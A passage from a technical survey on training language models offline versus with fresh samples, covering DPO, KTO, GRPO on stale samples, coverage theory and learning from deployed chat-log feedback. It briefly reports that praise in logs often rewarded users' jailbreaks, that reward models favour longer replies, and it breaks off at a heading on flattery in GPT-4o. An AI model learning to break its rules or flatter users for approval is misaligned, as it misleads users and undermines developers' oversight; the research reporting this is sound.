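Models trained with HyPO wrote better summaries than those trained with DPO and stayed closer to the starting policy. In a chat experiment with Llama 3, DPO lowered the average score on the MT-Bench conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, whereas HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's, so controlling drift from the starting policy closes only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

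An offline method can also discourage unlogged replies without sampling. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a pessimistic term that lowers the estimated reward of replies rare in the data. In the paper's DPO version, this term becomes an ordinary imitation loss on replies from a chosen baseline policy, which can represent the log. In the three-reply example, the loss for imitating the first reply is 0.23 under policy A and 2.30 under policy B, so adding this loss would favour policy A.

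Moving probability to unlogged replies is sometimes right, though. Suppose a model gives short, medium and long answers equally often and can learn only a general preference for longer or shorter answers. Training it on pairs in which people preferred medium answers to short ones might change the probabilities to 9% short, 24% medium and 67% long, making the preferred medium answers less likely than before. The model has generalised correctly if people would like long answers even more, as in a similar example by Song and colleagues, but wrongly if long answers ramble. We can't tell which is the case from the recorded pairs, because they don't include long answers.

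### How coverage improves during online training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how it changes over rounds of training. In each round, the current policy writes new pairs, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the policy. If a round has enough pairs, the new policy is closer to the ideal one and more often writes the replies that matter for the next comparison. This makes the next round's data more informative.

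Kim and colleagues prove that this greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Let C be the coverage constant, ε the permitted error in the policy's parameters, and D the largest possible distance between the starting and ideal parameters. Ignoring constant and minor factors, the numbers of comparisons are:

offline: C/ε²

online: the larger of D²/ε² and C · ln(D/ε)

If C is 10,000, D is 5 and ε is 0.1, offline training needs on the order of a million comparisons and online training needs about 40,000. Offline, poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed for every gain in precision, whereas online it adds comparisons mainly at the beginning of training.

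These results assume a simplified class of policies and a judge that labels every new pair according to people's true preferences. Such a judge amounts to a supply of fresh labels, whereas in Tang and colleagues' experiments the judge was a preference model trained on the old pairs. Kim and colleagues note that with an imperfect judge, training converges to that judge's preferences. Their theory therefore explains how new samples increase the benefit of good judgements, but not why sampling should help when all the judgements derive from the original log.

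In their experiments, a reward model also supplied the labels. On Reddit summaries, they compared five rounds of online DPO with five passes over the pairs from the first round. Online training improved considerably more, while offline training stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

In a test of general chat, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The rate rose to 41.3% with three passes of offline DPO, or to 45.4% with three rounds of online DPO instead. Offline training achieved about 70% of the online gain.

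### Whether judging is easier than writing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) look for a cause of the gap other than coverage. They prove that, under idealised conditions, online and offline training have the same best policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions. Labelling fresh samples with a reward model can't add information about people's preferences, so any advantage of online training must come from how real networks learn.

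The researchers trained offline and online versions on Reddit summaries with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the same human preferences selected the best and worst as a pair. Online training outperformed offline training by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same with less human data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new human judgements.

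Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that recognising a good reply can be simpler than writing one. For example, if a model learns to get through a maze from comparisons of paths, a judge only has to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction and so needs examples from all over the maze. In their account, online training first learns the simple judge and then uses sampling to find a policy that satisfies it, whereas DPO has to learn the complicated policy directly from the preference pairs.

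Several results fit this account. Ordinary reward models predicted held-out human preferences better than policies used as judges, even though both started from the same model and learned from the same data. They were also better at choosing the best of several new summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy did this nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

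The most useful tests used tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. In one, the summaries had only two words, so there was little to plan, and online training improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order. A judge would need the reference to score a summary, and a policy that had the reference could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task. A further pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum.

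### Which explanation fits best

The ranking experiments at Google DeepMind do not contradict Swamy and colleagues' results. They found that policies that ranked responses more accurately did not generate better ones, but they tested only policies as rankers. A separate reward model can rank responses accurately without generating any, and its scores on sampled responses can be used to improve the policy. Both groups found that separate models ranked responses more accurately than policies did.

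The shuffled replay is harder to explain with Swamy and colleagues' account. Those pairs carried all the labels that the simpler preference model gave during the online run, yet they hardly helped under IPO. A good preference model is therefore not enough if it compares replies that the policy is not currently likely to write.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that the lack of a proper KL penalty explains the whole gap, partly because their online and offline runs used the same DPO loss. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the loss restrains the policy only on the replies in its training pairs. In online runs the policy generates those pairs, so the loss restrains replies it actually gives. Their stronger objections are that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap completely, and that some methods work well with nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point.

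One of their own experiments suggests that samples from the current policy matter. They replaced the human data with pairs written entirely by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Online training from that policy did no better than offline DPO, because its new samples came from the same source as the recorded ones. But after offline DPO had changed the policy, a round of sampling from the changed policy improved it further.

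The experiments suggest that the gap between training with and without fresh samples comes mainly from a mismatch that grows during training. The recorded pairs are most useful while they resemble what the policy writes. As the policy moves away from them, a preference loss on the old pairs neither corrects its new habits nor keeps it from drifting towards unjudged replies. A reward model trained on the same pairs can still correct those habits because judging replies is easier than writing them. The quality and variety of the recorded replies explain much less of the gap under preference losses, although they matter a great deal for imitation. The evidence comes mainly from summaries and short chats judged by language models, so the size of the gap for human readers is less certain.

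Offline training can still be good enough. In the two tasks that Swamy and colleagues designed to make judging as hard as writing, fresh samples added almost nothing. On Chat arena, imitating the preferred replies worked as well offline as online. Tuning also matters, since Swamy and colleagues got considerably better results from offline DPO than earlier papers had reported.

Some of the remaining weakness may also come from DPO and IPO themselves. Hu and colleagues prove that if these losses improve a policy on prompts where π₀ was poor, they must also make it worse on prompts where π₀ was already ideal. Their alternative offline loss avoids this trade-off in theory. It also had a higher win rate than DPO and IPO against the preferred replies in a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, as judged by GPT-4. They did not compare it with online training, so it is still unknown how much of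 the gap a better offline loss could close.

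## How much new data closes the gap

Tang and colleagues compared training on a fixed set of pairs with generating new replies at every update. Between these extremes, a developer can renew the samples or the labels only occasionally. Researchers at Meta varied how often they renewed the samples, and researchers at Google DeepMind varied when they collected the labels.

### Renewing the samples less often

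In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss on replies generated by a second copy. After a set number of updates, they replaced the second copy with the latest version of the trained one. In the offline runs they never replaced it, so every reply came from the starting model.

The experiment covered mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each training pair contained a random correct solution and a random wrong one. For chat, the prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat. A publicly available reward model scored several replies to each message, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies formed the training pair. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 test and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-1106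 as the judge.

| Writing copy replaced | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | unstable |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 updates | not reported | 78.7% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Offline training achieved 56% of the fully online gain in mathematics and 46% in chat. Replacing the response-writing copy of the model every 100 updates closed the whole gap in mathematics, and replacing it every 10 updates closed nearly all of the gap in chat. The differences among the models trained with these periodic replacements are mostly noise. With GPT-4o as the judge, the three chat models trained this way had win rates between 59.4% and 60.7%, compared with 38.3% for the offline model.

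The size of the prompt set may explain why an interval of 100 updates worked only for mathematics, since old replies probably do more harm when the model trains on the same prompts repeatedly. Each chat update used 32 prompts, so 100 updates went through all 1,000 prompts about three times. In mathematics, each update used 64 problems, so 100 updates covered only 6,400 of more than 250,000.

The chat comparison also better isolates the effect of fresh samples. In the mathematics runs, the researchers updated the reference model π₀ in the DPO loss along with the copy that generated responses, except in the offline run. The loss therefore kept only the offline model tied to the starting point. Updating the reference improved stability, since online runs with a fixed reference tended to collapse into very short answers. In chat, every run used a fixed reference, and the gap was still large.

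The offline setting here is much more favorable than training on an old log of human feedback. The starting model wrote all the replies, so they were close to what the model would write early in training, which Tang and colleagues found to be the best case for offline training. A single automatic scorer also judged several replies to each prompt consistently. A customer-service log might have only one reply per prompt, written by a different system and carelessly rated, so the gap between training on it and training online could well be larger.

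Training on fresh samples improves only what the scorer rewards. Online training on the chat prompts lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. It also made chat replies longer, because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. The researchers had to correct for this when choosing which version of each model to keep.

### Collecting labels as the model changes

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, varied the labels instead. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already undergone supervised training. They simulated human raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair of replies, they converted the reward model's scores into a probability of preferring one reply over the other, then randomly drew a choice using that probability. Each choice counted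 as one label.

The researchers compared four ways of collecting labels:

1. In the offline version, the starting model wrote both replies for every label. A reward model learned from all the labels, and the policy then trained against it.
2. In the periodic version, the researchers retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points after every 25,600 labels. The new policy wrote the replies for the next labels.
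3. In the online version, both models changed a little after every 64 labels, and the latest policy always wrote the replies.
4. Information-directed exploration worked like the online version but also selected which replies to have judged.

Even the offline version used fresh samples, because the policy generated new replies throughout training and the finished reward model scored them. This setup resembles InstructGPT's third step rather than offline DPO, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of fresh labels.

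The fourth version selected replies by estimating where its reward model was uncertain. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights, so their predictions differed most where the labels provided little information. The policy generated 16 replies to each prompt, and of the 120 possible pairs, the program sent for labeling the one on which the networks' predictions differed most.

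Disagreement between the networks is different from a shared prediction that the choice will be close. If all 100 networks predict that people will choose the first reply half the time, the replies may be equivalent, and a label would add little information. If half the networks predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is also 50%, but a label helps to show which half is right. One test prompt was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

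With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched offline training on 200,000. The measure was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, with the simulated person as the judge. The periodic and online versions also did better than the offline one.

Fresh labels alone did not make training stable. Earlier online algorithms had improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. In the researchers' method, the training signal for a reply is its predicted chance of being chosen minus one half, so if the better reply has a 70% chance, its signal is +0.2 and the worse reply's is −0.2. They added a small constant to every signal, which amounts to lowering the baseline, as in Cao and colleagues' analysis. This prevented the deterioration, whereas stopping early or learning more slowly reduced performance.

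The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with a million labels collected this way matching a billion collected in advance. This is an extrapolation, since the training set had only 200,000 prompts with one label each. The researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n labels:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The exponent b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at a million imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. It is plausible that the advantage grows with more labels, because Kim and colleagues' theory also predicts this, but its size at a million labels is very uncertain.

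Some of the measured tenfold gain may come from better use of fresh samples, rather than from collecting labels later and choosing them better. The online versions also trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 replies, while the offline version used two random ones.

The simulated choices were random, but they also all followed one consistent set of preferences, whereas the annotators of eBay's titles barely agreed with one another. Collecting 20,000 real labels this way would take over 300 rounds, with people judging 64 pairs in each round before the model was updated again. A company with paid raters or a busy service might manage this, but not by using a log it already has.

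### Training on stale samples

Many online systems train on replies that are a few updates old, because some machines generate replies while others update the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how a strict limit on the age of replies can leave machines idle, while a loose one leads to older data. Discarding the oldest replies can also remove the hardest problems, because long solutions take longest to generate.

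The same link between length and age can make old samples look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh replies were correct, compared with 55.6% of replies one step old, but the older replies tended to answer harder problems. From the model's rate of improvement, *DORA* estimates that a three-step delay could lower accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point.

Much longer delays are a harder test, and most experiments on them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one solution in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO usually also clips the updates, so a token stops contributing once training has raised its probability by more than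 20% in a good solution or lowered it by more than 20% in a bad one.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* tested how often training needs new samples. Every run had 4,096 updates and the same total number of samples. Standard GRPO drew new samples every four updates, 1,024 times in all, while a modified version, μ-GRPO, drew a few very large sets. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

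| Method | Sets of samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1,024 | 47.3% |
| Standard GRPO | 4 | 41.8% |
| μ-GRPO | 8 | 47.3% |
| μ-GRPO | 4 | 48.0% |
| μ-GRPO | 2 | 46.1% |
| μ-GRPO | 1 | 45.7% |

Standard GRPO did badly with four sets because, after many updates on the same samples, clipping blocked updates on more and more tokens. Allowing probabilities to change much further restored fast learning, but training later collapsed. The collapse came from low-scoring solutions in which training had made a token extremely unlikely. The model would almost never write the text that follows such a token, but the updates keep changing that text's probabilities anyway. Ignoring the text after these tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the tokens themselves did not. By default, μ-GRPO drops a low-scoring solution entirely once any token in it becomes less than one ten-thousandth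 as likely as it was when the model wrote it.

With four sets, μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models. The exception was the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, on which μ-GRPO scored 48.2% and standard GRPO scored 50.3%. In a programming test, μ-GRPO raised the score from 8.2% to 38.6% in less than half the time standard GRPO took to reach 39.3%.

The last row of the table is offline training in Lanchantin and colleagues' sense, because the starting model wrote every solution. It scored only 1.6 points below standard GRPO, whereas offline DPO on Math500 scored 5 points below the online version. But the researchers used scores on the test benchmarks to choose which version of each model to report, which can hide a decline late in training.

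### Why occasional renewal helps

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a small example of how training on old samples can converge to the wrong reply. Three possible replies have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and the logging policy gave them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.58, so the second and third replies have advantages of 0.22 and 0.42. But the second appears six times as often. Weighted by frequency, its advantage is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, compared with 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the third, so plain training on this log converges to the second reply.

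New samples correct the mistake. Suppose training has nearly eliminated the first reply, and the model now gives the second 95% of the time and the third 5%. The average reward of its new samples is 0.81. The second reply is now slightly below average, so training starts to favour the third. This works only if the model still sometimes writes the best reply when it generates new samples.

Giving each reply a finite target, as Cheng and colleagues did, is another way to keep old samples from pushing the model too far. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) sets the targets relative to the copy of the model that wrote the samples. If two of eight solutions are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a KL penalty of strength 1, the target probability is 1.9 times the original for each correct solution and 0.7 times for each wrong one. The targets change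 only when a new copy writes the next samples.

With new samples every 50 updates, this method did better on three mathematics competitions than GRPO with samples at most one update old. For programming, the researchers used only two sets of samples. The model trained for about 400 updates on its own initial solutions, then generated new ones and trained on those. It matched DeepCoder, a GRPO-trained model with the same starting point, using about 200,000 samples instead of 650,000. The researchers picked the version that scored best of four on the test problems, which may have helped slightly.

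Clipping also limits the influence of old samples, and it seems to matter more than importance weights. Yao and colleagues removed the weights from a version of GRPO and got nearly the same results, but training collapsed without clipping. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1-billion-parameter model that made 32 updates on each set of samples. The model matched on-policy training on school mathematics with clipping, but without clipping it lost 3.5 to 6.3 points, whether or not it used importance weights.

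### Conflicting results on staleness

In other experiments, much smaller delays did harm. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per set of samples rose from 4 to 16. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) also saw GRPO become less stable as its samples aged, partly because low-scoring solutions dominated the updates. To counter this, they adjusted the clipping limits, aiming for good solutions to contribute at least 40% of the training signal.

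That remedy did not work in every later test. In *GAC* (2026), which trained on samples 16 updates old, BAPO and another method, M2PO, fell 4 to 5 points short of on-policy training on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper's own method scored 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. Yet *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* found M2PO only 0.2 points below standard GRPO on a similar model, with samples up to 1,024 updates old.

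The number of updates is probably a poor measure of staleness, because an update can change the model a little or a lot. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that runs with different random seeds collapsed at the same batch, so the settings mattered more than chance. Its analysis suggests that, under certain conditions, the sum of the learning rates up to that point largely determines when collapse occurs. If so, a run with a low learning rate could tolerate many more updates on old samples. Until researchers compare the methods under the same settings, we can't assume that a renewal interval that is safe for one model will work for another.

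### Conditions for using old samples

The successful runs on stale samples had several advantages over training on human feedback. As in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, the model had written every sample itself, with several attempts at each problem, and the software could record every probability. Yao and colleagues list data from other sources, such as experts, as future work.

The rewards were also checkable. When a program can verify answers, renewing the samples a few times also brings reliable new labels with little extra work. In chat, new samples bring only new predictions from the reward model.

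A company with a log of human preferences can still train a reward model on it and have the policy write new replies every few updates. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat results suggest that this would capture most of the benefit of fresh samples if the reward model is good. But the reward model would have learned only from the old system's replies. The offline version in Asghari and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation, and it needed ten times as many labels.

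## User feedback in the chat logs of deployed assistants

The logs of deployed assistants contain mostly conversation, which a program can't check the way it can check a mathematics answer. Developers therefore have to infer from the logs whether each user was satisfied, and today they usually use another language model to do this.

### What the logs contain

WildChat holds over a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. People could use the service for free in exchange for sharing their chats. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages:

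| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request or change of topic | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with a correction, clarification or complaint | 26.5% |
| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users ask for a better response about 21 times as often as they praise the assistant. After the fifth turn, these requests make up 83% of user messages, so a long conversation often means that the assistant keeps failing. Rewarding long conversations, as the MIT group tried doing, would be a bad choice for such a log.

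These shares are approximate because feedback is hard to detect automatically. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 109 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a log of a website where people compare chatbots. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

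Abandonment is even more ambiguous, since a user who leaves may have given up or got what they wanted. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. They discarded changes of topic and abandoned tasks as uninformative. Yet in one of their examples, they treat a user's silence and lack of a purchase as a complete rejection of the assistant's recommendations.

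### KTO: learning from single replies

A thumbs-down applies to one reply, but DPO needs two replies to the same prompt. Pairing a liked answer to one question with a disliked answer to another doesn't work, because the unknown term β · ln Z(x) cancels only when the prompt is the same. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply. It is named after two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each logged reply, let

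u = β · [ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − z]

The loss is then

L_KTO = average over the log of w · (1 − σ(u)) for good replies and w · (1 − σ(−u)) for bad ones

The reference point z estimates how far the policy has moved from π₀ overall. To compute it, KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with the reply to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO therefore needs no fresh samples. The weight w can differ between good and bad replies to make up for an imbalance in the logged data.

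At the start of training, u is 0 for every reply, so a reply with a weight of 1 has a loss of 0.5. If β is 0.1 and z stays at 0, making a good reply 100 times as likely lowers its loss to 0.39. No reply's loss can fall below zero, so KTO avoids the unlimited gains that make plain negative weights unstable. Its updates also shrink as u moves away from zero. Once training has cut the probability of every token in a bad 100-token reply by 40%, that reply has less than 3% of its original influence. A good reply loses influence in the same way if it becomes very unlikely under the model, which limits the damage from wrong labels but may also keep the model from learning from difficult examples.

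KTO still depends on what users praise. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In LMSYS they were also less clear and specific. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it complied, to encourage it to continue. Training on those labels would reward the model for breaking its rules.

### Rewriting replies that drew complaints

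A message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" tells a developer much more than a thumbs-down. Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used such messages to create the missing half of a DPO pair:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrites the criticised reply to take account of the user's message.
2. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply and the original becomes the rejected one.
3. A reward model removes rewrites that score below the original, and a second filter removes other low-quality examples.
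4. Llama trains on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss.

The rewrites are new samples, but Llama writes them before training starts, and nobody judges them. The prompt also includes a persona, which is a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model writes from earlier conversations.

To avoid training on GPT's output, the researchers in this experiment kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's replies with new ones written by Llama. The users' complaints were therefore paired with replies they had never seen. Llama could use the surrounding conversation when writing its replies, which probably limited the mismatch, but some complaints may have been about faults that the new replies didn't have.

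For the many requests with no useful follow-up from the user, Jin and colleagues based the reward on a persona drawn from the user's history. Llama generated 64 replies to each prompt, a reward model scored them based on the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed a DPO pair. This training was online because it used newly sampled replies, although it required no new human labels. The persona matters because users' preferences differ. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones.

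OpenAI's o3 model compared each trained model's replies with the original ChatGPT replies in conversations from 100 held-out users. The table also shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Held-out users | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Replies rewritten without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Replies rewritten with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Online, general reward | 47.9% | 77.0% |
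| Online, persona-based reward | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting with the feedback added 19.5 points for held-out users, but 13.8 of those points came without using the feedback. On AlpacaEval, which has no user history, feedback and personas made almost no difference. The high scores there came from fresh samples and a good reward model, and the log mainly supplied the prompts. Personas did help with personalisation, where the persona-based reward won 61.0% of comparisons, compared with 52.7% for the general reward.

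Ten people also compared replies to other users' messages. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time, and preferred the model trained with persona-based rewards to the untrained Llama 74.0% of the time. These comparisons confirm that training helped, but they don't show that the users' feedback was the reason.

Training on rewrites from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. A persona condenses a person's private conversations into a profile, and Jin and colleagues leave methods for protecting privacy to future work.

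### Short questions and detailed requests

Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write the new replies and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows scores after training on WildChat data.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
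|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints gave both models their best MT-Bench scores. On WildBench, however, it gave worse scores than ignoring the complaints, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before fine-tuning. With LMSYS data, using the complaints also lowered WildBench scores, and it raised MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. Most of the reliable improvement came from copying GPT-4o-mini, much as the eBay model had improved by copying a better translation system.

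Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on users' complaints learns to guess at wishes they didn't state. This helps when a request is vague, but WildBench requests usually state what the user wants, and a model that adds things nobody asked for follows those requests less closely.

Meta's results look better partly because of filtering. Without it, training on user-guided rewrites improved the win rate with held-out users by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 in the filtered version of the same test.

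### What model judges miss

Automatic judges may also undervalue feedback. To test this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors, such as reversed cause and effect, in good answers to 500 difficult questions. Two models then revised the answers to improve them, using different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

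| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It helped, but for Qwen a full correction brought three times the gain.

The researchers then used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They first removed feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model classified only 48% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. With the remaining feedback, Gemini resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases instead of 70%, and Qwen in 53% instead of 26%.

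Yet a stronger Gemini model, acting as a judge, often failed to prefer the better answer. In real cases where only the answer written with feedback resolved the issue, it chose that answer 34% of the time when Gemini wrote the revisions and 54% when Qwen did. It tended to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections. Judges also did worse on errors they could not have fixed without help, which suggests that users have information the models lack.

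The figures for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because a human annotator agreed well with the automatic check on the former (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the latter (0.24). The check also tests whether the new answer addresses the feedback, which favours answers written with the feedback in view. The experiment did not train any model. Problems that a judge misses could explain why reward-model scores in Liu and colleagues' study showed little benefit from feedback. They explain the WildBench losses less well, because those scores were for new requests that no user had commented on.

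### Separating useful feedback from noise

If half the feedback is personal or unclear, a developer has to decide what each message should change. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split messages into corrections that any good answer would need, optional refinements, and parts that are unusable for training. In WildFB, a set of real conversations from WildChat, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts as corrections, 43% as refinements and 38% as unusable.

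Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each useful kind of feedback. One adapter learns to write as the original model would if it had been given the corrections beforehand. The other takes the resulting reply and either leaves it unchanged or suggests a refinement. Training a 14-billion-parameter model this way on WildFB raised its accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 65.9% to 69.7%. Its win rate against the logged replies rose by only about one point.

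Removing the training examples in which the second adapter should leave a reply unchanged cut IFEval accuracy to 57.6%, well below the untrained model's. This supports Liu and colleagues' explanation of the WildBench losses, since a model that has learned only to refine its answers does so even when that makes them worse.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) filters user logs by how surprising the feedback is. Its system, UNO, turns each user's feedback into rules, such as "use a non-technical style", and groups similar cases. The model also guesses the rules without seeing the feedback. If its guesses are close, UNO trains an adapter to answer that group of requests directly. If they are far off, or the adapter performs poorly when checked, UNO trains a critic that suggests changes to the original model's draft.

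UNO beat the untrained model in all eight combinations of two models and four types of task. Ordinary DPO on the pairs UNO made from the logs scored below the untrained model in five of the eight, as did supervised training on the preferred replies. In the most extreme case, the untrained model scored 46.5, DPO 32.6 and UNO 52.6.

Surprising feedback may be wrong, or it may contain information the model lacks. UNO's critic is a reasonable compromise because it can use such feedback without changing the weights of the model that writes the answer. But those eight tests used simulated users, who give unusually helpful feedback. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a fault. The feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks from the same simulated benchmark, compared with 50.4% of tasks from real conversations.

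### Purchases and polite thanks

A purchase is easier to interpret correctly than a message. Zhang and colleagues took 7,001 anonymised JD.com sessions that ended in a purchase and had Qwen3-8B write new recommendations for them. The model received a larger reward the higher it ranked the product the shopper had bought. Like eBay's search queries, a recorded purchase can be used to score any number of new samples without further labelling. The trained model put the bought product first in 41.1% of test sessions, compared with 26.8% before training and 28.7% after supervised training on selected logged replies. However, the model gets no reward for recommending a product the shopper never saw, even if the shopper would have preferred it.

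Zhang and colleagues then trained the assistant on follow-up messages. A language model judged that 60.2% of replies resolved the shopper's concern, up from 56.8% after the purchase training. One published example is a reason to treat that figure with caution. A shopper wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the logged reply listed sets due the next day. The trained assistant recommended two of the same brands and mentioned 30-minute delivery. The judge counted the concern as resolved, although the example includes no delivery times to support the claim.

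Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a model that kept learning from reactions for weeks. The model, a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When attempts were accepted based on their true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 and stayed there.

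The other judge was a small, fixed model that read only the simulated user's request and reaction. One version misclassified polite farewells as approval, such as "thank you so much for trying" after a failed attempt. Three of five runs fell to scores of 0–3 after training on one to three such failures on the first night. Mostly, the model had stopped completing purchases, a simple behavior that a few examples could teach or undo.

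A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks but fell to 9–22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of the attempts they trained on were failures. These runs trained on only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp does not know whether that caused the decline.

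User reactions can mislead training even when they are read correctly, because users can't always see the outcome. In a customer-service test, simulated customers sincerely thanked the agent for changes to bookings or orders that it had got wrong. About 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures, and the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. The mistaken thanks explain only part of this drop, because training only on verified successes also lowered the rate, to 13%. All the users were simulated and the models were very small, so large assistants may not decline at the same speed.

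### Thumbs-up data and flattery in GPT-4o

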